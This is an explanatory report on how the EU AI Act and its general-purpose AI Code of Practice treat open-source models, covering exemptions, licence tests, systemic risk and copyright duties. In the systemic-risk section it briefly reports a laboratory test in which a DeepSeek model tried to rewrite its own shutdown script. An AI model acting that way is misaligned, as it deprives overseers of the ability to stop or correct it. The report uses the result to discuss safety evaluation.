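# How the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats open-source models

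## What the Transparency chapter requires and what it waives for open-source models

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, typically large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

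The duties in Chapter V fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model or has it developed and then places it on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A provider need not charge for the model or be based in Europe. A company in California that uploads a model's weights (the numbers set during training) to a public repository for free download is therefore a provider. Open-source developers have the same duties as other providers, except where an exemption applies.

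Article 53(1), in the consolidated text of the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), puts four duties on providers:

- **(a) Technical documentation.** The provider keeps an up-to-date file on the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hands it to the authorities on request.
- **(b) Information for downstream providers.** Companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems must get enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act.
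- **(c) A copyright policy.** The provider adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- **(d) A training-content summary.** The provider publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of what it trained the model on.

Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing a model on the market. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and deals with the authorities on the provider's behalf. For models with systemic risk, the Act's most capable class, Article 55 adds duties on risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

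### The Code and what signing it brings

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the detail that the Act leaves open on these duties. Independent experts drafted the Code with input from industry, civil society and others, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Transparency chapter covers duties (a) and (b), the Copyright chapter covers duty (c), and the Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. For duty (d), the training-content summary, providers use a separate Commission template.

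Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers that don't sign can show compliance by other adequate means. The European Commission expects them to report those means, for instance through a gap analysis that compares their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter.

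Signing the Code does not give a provider a safe harbour. Only compliance with a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, gives a provider a legal presumption that it has met its duties. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the Act's timetable. For now, the Code is the most convenient route to compliance, but following it does not conclusively prove that a provider has complied.

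William Fry questioned whether the Code was really voluntary, since signatories got a lenient first year while non-signatories faced immediate legal risk. That seems somewhat overstated, because although the duties bound everyone from August 2025, the Commission could not fine anyone, signatory or not, until August 2026.

### Commitment 1 and its three measures

The Transparency chapter contains one commitment, on documentation, and three measures for carrying it out. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a web copy of the Code's text, gives the measures in full.

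**Measure 1.1** requires a signatory to have documented every item in the Model Documentation Form, a template attached to the chapter, by the time it places a model on the market. Filling in the Form itself is optional, so a provider can keep its own format if it covers every item. The signatory must update the documentation when something relevant changes, including when it releases a new version of the same model, and keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market.

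In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), for which Oliver and Bommasani led the transparency work, the Form had fields for the model's architecture and size, licence and distribution channels, intended uses, required hardware and software, training steps, the origin of its training data, and the computation and energy used in training. Many answers are short. The draft recommended 20 words on the architecture and 200 on the training process, and specified energy use in megawatt-hours to two significant figures. William Fry noted that the final version doubled the allowance for the training process to 400 words.

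Each item in the Form carries a mark showing who may see it. The European Commission, in its published answers to common questions about the guidelines, describes the two sets of information. Downstream providers get what they need to build with the model:

- the tasks it is meant for and any acceptable use policy (terms that forbid certain uses);
- its architecture, parameters, and input and output formats;
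- instructions and tools for integrating it;
- the type and provenance of the data, and how the provider curated it.

The information for authorities overlaps with the downstream list on architecture and data, but also includes the training process, computing resources and energy consumption. A start-up building a legal assistant on someone else's model would therefore learn what kinds of data went into it, but would not be entitled under the Form to know how much computation the training took.

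Authorities receive the part of the documentation intended for them only on request. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its task. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Any recipient must keep the information confidential.

**Measure 1.2** requires signatories to publish contact details, normally on their websites, so that the AI Office and downstream providers can request information. Signatories must answer the AI Office within the period set in its request. Downstream providers receive the items marked for them and can ask for more if they need it to understand the model or comply with the Act. Signatories must answer these further requests within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, but may protect their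 trade secrets. The chapter also encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the documentation.

**Measure 1.3** requires signatories to check the records for quality and integrity, keep them as evidence of compliance, and protect them against unintended alteration. It encourages signatories to follow established technical standards but does not require it.

### What falls away for open-source models, and what stays

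Commitment 1 ends with an exception for open-source models. A provider need not follow the three measures for a model with a free and open-source licence, as long as the release meets the conditions of Article 53(2) of the Act and the model does not pose systemic risk.

The chapter repeats the exemption in Article 53(2) and adds none of its own. Article 53(2) exempts providers from the duties in Article 53(1)(a) and (b) if their models meet two conditions. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. On the same conditions, Article 54(6) waives the duty to appoint an authorised representative. Neither exemption covers models with systemic risk, however open their licence.

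| Duty | Article | Qualifying open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | 53(1)(a) | Waived | Owed |
| Information for downstream providers | 53(1)(b) | Waived | Owed |
| Authorised representative, if outside the EU | 54 | Waived | Owed |
| Copyright policy | 53(1)(c) | Owed | Owed |
| Training-content summary | 53(1)(d) | Owed | Owed |

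The European Commission explains the split by noting that anyone can inspect published weights and architecture, but that these reveal little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

The open-source exemption comes from the Act, so it applies whether or not a provider has signed the Code, and within the Code it affects only the Transparency chapter. The common shorthand that open-source models are "exempt from the Code" is therefore wrong, or at least badly misleading. The Copyright chapter still applies to an open-source provider that signs it, because the exemption does not remove duty (c), and the Safety and Security chapter covers open models with systemic risk as much as closed ones. The training-content summary is not part of the Code, and no licence removes the requirement to publish it.

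The waiver also does not cover Article 53(3), which requires providers to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities as necessary. An exempt developer need not keep documentation ready for inspection, but it probably cannot ignore a letter from the AI Office.

### When someone who modifies an open model becomes a provider

People download open models largely to change them, most often by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. If every fine-tune made its author a provider, thousands of small developers would need a copyright policy and a training-content summary. The European Commission avoids this by treating someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is more than one third of the computation used to train the original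 model.

Suppose the original model took 3×10^24 FLOP to train, which puts the one-third threshold at 10^24 FLOP. A company that continues training the model with 1.2×10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold and becomes the provider of the modified model. Fine-tuning with 5×10^22 FLOP, a sixtieth of the original training compute, stays well below the threshold.

However, the second company's position depends on knowing the original model's training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know this figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For an original model without systemic risk, that threshold is one third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, which is one thirtieth of the threshold in the example. The same fine-tune, at 5×10^22 FLOP, would then make the company a provider.

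The technical documentation must include the computation used for training, but the waiver relieves open-source developers of recording it. People who modify an open model can try to estimate the figure, since training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. They can get the parameter count from the weights, but not the amount of data. An open-source developer who wants others to build on a model without legal worry therefore has a good reason to publish the computation figure anyway.

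A modifier whose changes are large enough to make it a provider has narrower duties than the original developer would. Its documentation need cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training-content summary need cover only the data used for it. A modifier from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative. If the modifier releases the result on terms that satisfy Article 53(2), it should no longer need the documentation or the representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary for the new data. None of this relief applies if the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier takes on all the duties for that class.

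The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. It may revise the test as modifiers use more computation.

### How the waiver took its final form

By March 2025, Oliver and Bommasani's *Third Draft* already exempted "providers of open-source AI models" that met the conditions of Article 53(2), with the same exception for systemic risk as the final text. The final text replaced that loose label with the Act's own phrase, a free and open-source licence. William Fry presented this as the end of a longstanding uncertainty for the open-source community, but only the wording had changed since the third draft.

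The changes were larger for providers that must document their models. The third draft required them to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after withdrawing a model, but the final text counts the ten years from the day the model went on the market. For a model launched in 2026 and withdrawn in 2030, the duty now ends in 2036 instead of 2040. The final text also replaces a promise to act "in a timely manner" with a 14-day limit for answering downstream providers.

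### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

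The EU amended the Act between those two August dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and made many other changes. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It did not change the open-source exemption. The list of amendments goes from Article 50 straight to Article 56, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up version shows no change to Article 53(2) or Article 54(6).

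The Omnibus amendment that affects the Code is in Article 56(6). It removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and so give it general validity across the Union. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need formal approval.

The European Commission issued its guidelines on 18 July 2025, a year before the Omnibus, so their passage on the deleted power is out of date. Their interpretation of the exemption rests on Articles 53(2) and 54(6), which the Omnibus did not change. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

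## Which open releases qualify for the exemption

The Commission bases its enforcement on its guidelines, so in practice a provider has to satisfy the Commission's reading of Article 53(2). Under that reading, the provider must meet the conditions on the licence, publication and systemic risk, and must also not charge for access, use, modification or distribution, in money or in kind.

A provider that fails any condition loses the whole exemption for that model. The provider decides for itself whether a release qualifies, because nobody certifies it in advance. If it wrongly claims the exemption, it has owed the documentation since the day it released the model.

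### What the licence must allow

Under the European Commission's definitions of the four rights, access means that anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify users for safety reasons, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Use means that the provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with the model. Modification and distribution mean that people can alter the model and pass it on, changed or unchanged. The provider may require credit, and may require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms, as copyleft software licences do.

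Standard software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 pass this test easily, since they ask for little more than a copyright notice. The Commission gives examples of terms that fail:

- limits to non-commercial or research use;
- bans on distributing the model or parts of it;
- additional licensing once a product exceeds a certain number of users;
- separate commercial licences for specific uses.

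A licence may still qualify for the exemption if it restricts uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A ban on using the model to design pathogens should therefore be acceptable, but a ban on using it to train a competing model should not, because it protects the developer's market position rather than public safety.

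### Payment in money or in data

The Commission reads "monetisation" broadly. It covers dual licensing in which academics use the model for free and companies pay, and paid support that the model needs to work. It also covers a model available only on the provider's own platform, if users have to pay or see paid advertisements there.

Personal data also counts as payment, unless the provider processes it strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. For example, a release doesn't qualify if its download page asks for a name, an employer and an email address and the company's sales team then uses the list, even if the model is free to download and its licence meets the requirements. Developers often require such forms before a download, so this condition could disqualify some models that their developers consider free.

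A company that gives away a model's weights can also sell hosted access, support or a premium version with extra features without losing the exemption, as long as these paid services are optional. Transactions between microenterprises, the EU's smallest class of company, do not count as monetisation.

### What the provider must publish

To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights, describe its architecture and explain how to use it, in enough detail that other people can run, change and redistribute it. The usage information must cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the instructions, tools and infrastructure needed to build it into a system. Downstream providers would otherwise have received much of this information under Article 53(1)(b), so the exemption saves an open developer less work than it first appears to. For the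 exemption, the Commission does not require providers to publish the training data or the training code.

### Systemic risk and one model in four versions

A model has systemic risk under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

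Suppose a company trains a language model and publishes full information on its architecture and use. Whether it qualifies then depends on the terms of release and the training compute:

| Licence | Access | Training compute | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Free download | 2×10^24 FLOP | Yes |
| Apache 2.0 plus an extra licence above 50 million users | Free download | 2×10^24 FLOP | No, because of the user threshold |
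| Apache 2.0 | Only on the company's paid platform | 2×10^24 FLOP | No, because of monetisation |
| Apache 2.0 | Free download | 1.2×10^25 FLOP | No, because the Act presumes systemic risk |

A firm with 2,000 customers falls below the user threshold, so it can do everything with the model that it could do under plain Apache 2.0. The provider must still document the model for everyone, because the Commission asks whether the licence gives these rights to all users.

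At 1.2×10^25 FLOP, the company can contest the classification. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which can be before training starts, since developers plan their compute in advance. With the notification, it can submit evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time and considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so a model slightly over it and well behind the frontier has a plausible case. The burden of proof is on the company, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission regards those as managing the risk rather than showing that there is none. If the company succeeds, the classification no longer applies and the model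 should regain the exemption, since its licence has not changed.

### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Anyone can download them, but the licence sets an extra condition for "Model as a Service" companies, which run models for paying customers. If such a company and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any 12 months, they need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially.

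K3 therefore fails the Commission's test. The clause requires a separate commercial licence for a specific use, and it resembles the Commission's example of a dual licence that charges for use above a certain scale. Moonshot must provide the full documentation and appoint an authorised representative in the EU, whatever K3's training compute was. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* describes the clause's threshold as "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

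The licence of the previous model, Kimi K2, would probably have qualified, unlike K3's. Moonshot had added only one paragraph to the MIT licence, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" (Willison, 2026). That condition depends on scale, but it requires only credit, which the Commission allows.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, kept the MIT licence for its V4-Pro model, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a comparison of recent Chinese licences. At the same time, it raised the peak price of its hosted service by 350%. The increase doesn't affect the exemption, because people can use the weights without buying the hosted service. V4-Pro's licence meets the Commission's conditions, so whether the model is exempt depends mainly on whether it has systemic risk.

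A company can be exempt for one model and not for another. Huxiu reports that Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 but restricted commercial use of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. MiniMax banned all commercial use of M2.7 and relaxed this to a $20 million revenue threshold for M3, but M3 still falls outside the Commission's definition.

The exemption seems too small a reward to change these decisions. Huxiu reports that Moonshot has discussed taking up to 30% of cloud companies' revenue from K3. Reuters, as relayed in Slashdot's *China's Moonshot In Talks With Microsoft, Amazon, Google Over K3 Revenue Sharing* (2026), named the three largest American cloud firms among the companies in talks with Moonshot. Filling in a documentation file with mostly short answers is a small burden compared with that revenue. The exemption matters more to developers of smaller models, who have less to gain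 from restrictive terms and fewer people to do the paperwork.

### How strict the definition should be

Critics call it "openwashing" when a company markets a model as open source while withholding rights or materials that open source normally includes. The Open Source Initiative, the American non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition for software, has long objected to the practice. Its definition forbids licences that discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, so a licence that excludes large competitors or military use is not open source under that definition.

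In April 2025, while the Commission was preparing its guidelines, 31 members of the European Parliament asked it to take a similarly strict line. Their letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (Sippel, Gregorová, Ruotolo and colleagues, 2025), used Meta's Llama models as its example. The members objected that Meta banned using Llama to train other AI systems and required anyone who built a highly successful product on it to negotiate a special licence. They wrote that such AI is open only "until a business wants to compete with them".

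Both complaints were somewhat overstated by then. Meta had dropped the flat ban on training other models with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and asked instead that developers put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Only companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needed the special licence, so a start-up that grew past that size later did not. But the basic point holds, because Llama's licence withholds rights from some users based on their size. The Commission's guidelines, published three months after the letter, exclude licences of that kind, and therefore exclude Llama, although they don't name it.

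The Commission gave the members of Parliament much less of what they wanted on training data. They argued that when a developer withholds code and information about its data, smaller companies building on the model cannot assess the risks of bias or the risks to data protection and copyright. The Open Source Initiative takes the same view in its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024. The definition requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but the Commission does not require either for the exemption.

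The Commission had a good legal reason not to require disclosure of training data. Article 53(2) lists what a provider must publish, and training data is not on the list, so non-binding guidelines could hardly add it. The Act deals with data through the training-content summary instead. With a data condition, very few models would have qualified for the exemption, because few developers that release models under MIT or Apache 2.0 disclose their data in enough detail to meet it. The drawback of the Commission's approach is that a model can count as free and open-source under EU law even if nobody outside the company could rebuild it.

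The Commission also allows safety terms in a licence, which the Open Source Initiative does not. The argument for allowing them is that a developer cannot recall weights or monitor their use after release, and a licence term gives it a legal claim against someone who misuses them. The argument for the Initiative's rule is that criminals ignore licences, while law-abiding users must work out what a vague ban covers, often with only the developer's interpretation to guide them. The Commission's requirement that the criteria be proportionate and objective partly addresses this problem, but it doesn't specify how long a list of forbidden uses can get before it stops being proportionate. The same question arises with the acceptable use policies in the Copyright chapter.

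The Commission is stricter than the Open Source Initiative about charging money. The Initiative's Open Source Definition lets a developer sell copies of its software if buyers are free to share them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that charges for access to the model loses the exemption, even if the Initiative has approved its licence.

### Whether small teams can carry the systemic-risk duties

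Hugging Face, which hosts most public model weights, raised a different objection in *EU AI Act* (March 2025). The third draft of the Code required developers of models with systemic risk to assess four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Hugging Face accepted that developers could measure the risk of cyber offence and that collaboration could reduce the cost. It called assessing the other three an "impossible challenge" for open developers. It argued that there was no scientific consensus on how to test for them, so a small team that relied on open, shared methods could never prove it had been diligent, while a rich company could always produce results that sounded relevant. It also described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard.

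The drafters tried to reassure small developers by estimating that only 5 to 15 companies would have models in this class. Hugging Face disagreed because it saw small, focused teams reaching state-of-the-art performance by building on other people's open models. It also noted that the draft tied proportionality mostly to the size of the risk, not the size of the developer. It proposed moving the four disputed risks to a secondary list, at least until the Code's next review, but the final Code kept them all on the main list.

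The Commission reasons that open release justifies waiving transparency duties because it makes a model transparent. It denies the exemption to models with systemic risk because, for them, this is "not sufficient". It doesn't explain why, but the reason is presumably that publishing weights lets outsiders study a model without ensuring that anyone has tested it for dangerous capabilities before release, and the weights can't be taken back afterward.

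Part of Hugging Face's worry is about teams that adapt existing models, and the Commission's one-third threshold for modifiers has since eased it. Teams that train from scratch would spend about $14 million on compute before reaching the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, assuming 7 million chip-hours at $2 an hour on chips that sustain 4×10^14 operations per second. Most volunteer projects and university groups could not afford that, though a well-funded start-up could. Better algorithms could also reduce the compute needed for frontier capabilities.

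There is little evidence on the size of the class. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first information requests, which concerned systemic risk, to more than 30 providers. That is more than twice the upper end of the drafters' estimate of 5 to 15. The estimate may still be right, because the Commission has not published the list of recipients and a provider could receive a request without having a model in the class.

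There is better evidence on whether an open developer can assess the four dangers. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, nearly the same list that Hugging Face called impossible. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes how it works. DeepSeek compares each new model, in each risk area, with the strongest open-weight model and with the frontier:

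- A model below the strongest open-weight model can go out after the normal safety evaluation.
- A model that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval.
- If a model reaches the frontier, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

DeepSeek also tests models intended for open release without the safeguards of its hosted service, because those safeguards do not come with the download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters on. This laboratory result doesn't establish that people could lose control of the model in ordinary use. But it measures a danger that Hugging Face had described as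 close to science fiction, and it supports the Commission's view that being open does not make a capable model safe.

DeepSeek wrote the policy itself, and Liu (2026) points out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. We can also learn little from the policy about small teams, because models in the upper two tiers need approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people, drawn from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations staff. A ten-person developer has no such departments, so Hugging Face's complaint that the Code scales its demands to the risk and not to the developer still applies to any team of that size that does reach the frontier.

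## The copyright duties that open-source providers keep

The European Commission still requires open-source providers to summarize their training content and have a copyright policy, which must include finding and respecting rights reservations. It keeps these duties because someone who downloads an open model cannot tell from the weights which books the developer used for training, or whether it respected the authors' objections.

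Rights reservations come from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Training a model involves copying works, which normally requires the rightholder's permission. Article 4 of the directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for that purpose unless the rightholder has expressly reserved their rights, or opted out, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website. After an opt-out, a developer needs permission to use the work.

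The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether the exception covers the training of language models. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026), one of the Court's advisers, found that training involves copying, and that allowing it under the exception would not unreasonably prejudice rightholders. But the case was a publisher's suit against Google, and Szpunar considered its questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. The Court may therefore leave those questions unanswered.

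### The five measures of the Copyright chapter

The Copyright chapter offers providers a way to show that they have a policy. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, who led the drafting of the chapter, set out five measures for signatories:

- **1.1 Policy.** Write the policy as a single document, keep it up to date, and decide who in the organisation is responsible for it.
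- **1.2 Lawful access.** When crawling the web, do not bypass paywalls or similar barriers, and skip websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.
- **1.3 Rights reservations.** Use crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that crawlers should leave alone. Respect other machine-readable opt-outs if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are widely used and agreed on in an EU-level process.
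- **1.4 Infringing outputs.** Take steps to stop the model from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, and prohibit infringing uses or warn against them.
- **1.5 Complaints.** Give rightholders a contact point and a way to complain electronically, and deal with their complaints within a reasonable time.

Of the five measures in the Code's copyright chapter, only Measure 1.4 has a special rule for open-source models. A provider that follows all five can show that it has a copyright policy, but a rightholder can still sue it for infringement.

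Measures 1.2 and 1.3 apply to providers that crawl the web or have someone crawl it for them. Many open developers instead train on datasets compiled by others, such as the web snapshots published by the non-profit Common Crawl. Earlier drafts of the Code would have required checks on third-party datasets. The drafters dropped this requirement after every group of stakeholders had criticised it, according to *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a post by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for users' rights in copyright. William Fry sees the deletion as a "blind spot", because providers can now acquire a dataset without asking how its compiler collected the material. The deletion spares a three-person team from having to check billions of pages, which it could never do. But copyright law still applies to third-party datasets, so a developer can comply fully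 with the Code and still infringe copyright.

Developers that do their own crawling can't be sure which opt-outs count besides robots.txt. COMMUNIA argues that robots.txt works poorly for music and video because rightholders often distribute them through other companies' platforms. A musician, for example, can't edit a streaming service's robots.txt file. The Commission held a workshop on opt-out protocols on 2 June 2026, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). In October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a response to a Commission consultation, still listed the lack of an agreed standard as a problem, along with the difficulty of finding out whether a work is under copyright.

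Creative Commons wants a standard and an EU registry for opt-outs. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) says the Commission was already finalising a study of such a registry. The registry would identify works by digital fingerprints of their content. This could help open developers more than another crawling protocol would, because they could check a downloaded dataset against the registry without knowing which website each item came from.

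### What goes into the training-content summary

The AI Office's template, published with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), has three sections.

The first identifies the provider and the model, and describes the training data in broad terms. For text, the provider selects one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The provider also gives the date it last collected data and describes the languages covered.

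The second section lists the sources, in more or less detail depending on their type:

| Source | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightholders | Only that it has such licences, and for which kinds of media |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
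| Its own web crawling | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, types of site and the most-used domains |
| User data | Which of its services the data came from |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |

A public dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for that medium. For crawled data, a provider must name the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For a crawl of 50,000 domains, a large company has to list 5,000, while a start-up lists 1,000 because 5% would be 2,500. A developer that relies on Common Crawl's snapshots doesn't need a domain list, since the template treats them as a public dataset.

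In the third section, the provider describes how it removed illegal content and respected opt-outs, including those that the compilers of its third-party datasets honoured. The provider therefore still has to learn something about where those datasets came from, even though the Code no longer requires checks.

The provider must publish the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than the day it places the model on the market. If it continues training on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

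A novelist cannot learn from the summary whether a developer used a particular book. The Commission thought that listing individual works would go beyond the "summary" that the Act requires, and it also wanted to protect trade secrets. It recommends that providers tell rightholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that the summary doesn't list, but providers may refuse.

### SmolLM3 as an example

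Hugging Face published a summary of the training content for SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz graded this summary and four other documents against up to 242 criteria in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They scored each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and gave more weight to the criteria they considered important.

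SmolLM3's summary scored 96% for transparency on public datasets and 92% on data processing, the section that covers opt-outs. It got only 60% on synthetic data, where Hugging Face had left out the template's field for data-generating models that are on the market and put its contents in the field for those that are not. The graders also found the web page hard to save or export, which matters to a rightholder who wants to keep evidence. Overall, the summary got a B+ for both transparency and usefulness.

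SmolLM3 builds on an earlier model, and the summary does not describe that model's data. Blankvoort and colleagues did not deduct points for this because they assumed that the earlier model predated the duty. Such gaps should shrink after August 2027, when the duty extends to older models.

The summary for Apertus, a family of four open models from Switzerland, received the best grades, an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Its developers had followed the template closely and marked the sections that did not apply. The grades show how well a provider filled in the template, but only someone with access to the training data could check whether the list of sources is complete.

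### Why open developers warn users and others prohibit

Measure 1.4(b) requires most signatories to prohibit copyright-infringing uses in their acceptable use policy or terms. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence only has to "alert users to the prohibition of copyright infringing uses" in the accompanying documentation. A sentence in the model card, the description that comes with a download, should be enough.

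A prohibition in the terms can give the provider its own claim against a user who infringes someone's copyright, whereas the warning only reminds users of a law that already binds them. An open developer that follows the Code by giving the warning also doesn't have to work out whether a prohibition would disqualify it from the exemption. A narrow ban on infringement might be allowed, because the Commission accepts proportionate licence terms against significant risks to fundamental rights, and EU law counts intellectual property among those rights.

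Early drafts of the Code were much less accommodating, requiring every signatory to have an acceptable use policy and to prohibit certain uses. In *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules*, the Open Source Initiative gives its account of how that changed. It joined the drafting process and objected in the first round of feedback. When the second draft brought no improvement, it wrote to the chairs with several like-minded organisations.

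The Open Source Initiative had two main objections. First, a list of forbidden uses conflicts with the freedom to use software for any purpose, which is part of the Open Source Definition, so developers would have had to choose between following the Code and being open source. Second, such bans can't be enforced on a downloaded model, because a user can ignore them or pass the model on without them. The Initiative also feared that companies would avoid open models if they weren't sure the developers could comply with the law.

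The objection about enforcement is somewhat overstated, because a developer can sue over a breach if it finds out who is responsible. The conflict with open licences was the stronger argument, because the Act grants an exemption for using those licences.

The third draft, in March 2025, made acceptable use policies optional and exempted open-source models from the ban on infringing uses. The final text added the warning, which the law firm Freshfields lists as a new obligation. COMMUNIA nevertheless welcomed the final wording for keeping the earlier improvements for open source. The warning is a small requirement, since it takes one sentence and leaves the licence unrestricted.

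### Technical safeguards in a model that anyone can change

Part (a) of Measure 1.4 requires all signatories, including those that provide open-source models, to implement "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (Osborne, Gahntz, Kaffee and colleagues, 2025) accordingly includes safeguards in its checklist for open-source providers.

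The drafters changed this part several times. COMMUNIA recounts that they first proposed measures for downstream systems, which would in effect have required output filters, then targeted outputs that resembled protected works, and then memorisation, a model's ability to recite passages from its training data. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that the third draft asked for "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk that memorisation would repeatedly lead to infringing outputs. The drafters then dropped the word "memorisation" because it had no legal definition. William Fry reads the final version as moving from reducing the risk to actively preventing it. The technical duty therefore became stricter, even though open developers were relieved of the less laborious duty to prohibit uses.

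A company that runs its own chatbot can compare each answer with a database of protected texts, block close matches, and improve the filter when a rightholder complains. Downloaded weights include neither the filter nor its updates. A developer can train the model itself to refuse requests for song lyrics, for example, but someone else can undo that training by fine-tuning the model.

Safeguards that a developer applies before and during training last longer than filters, because removing a filter does not help a user extract a passage that the model never memorised. The developer can remove duplicates from the data, since models are more likely to memorise passages that appear many times, and test whether the model recites well-known works before releasing it. A user can still fine-tune the model on a pirated novel until it recites the novel.

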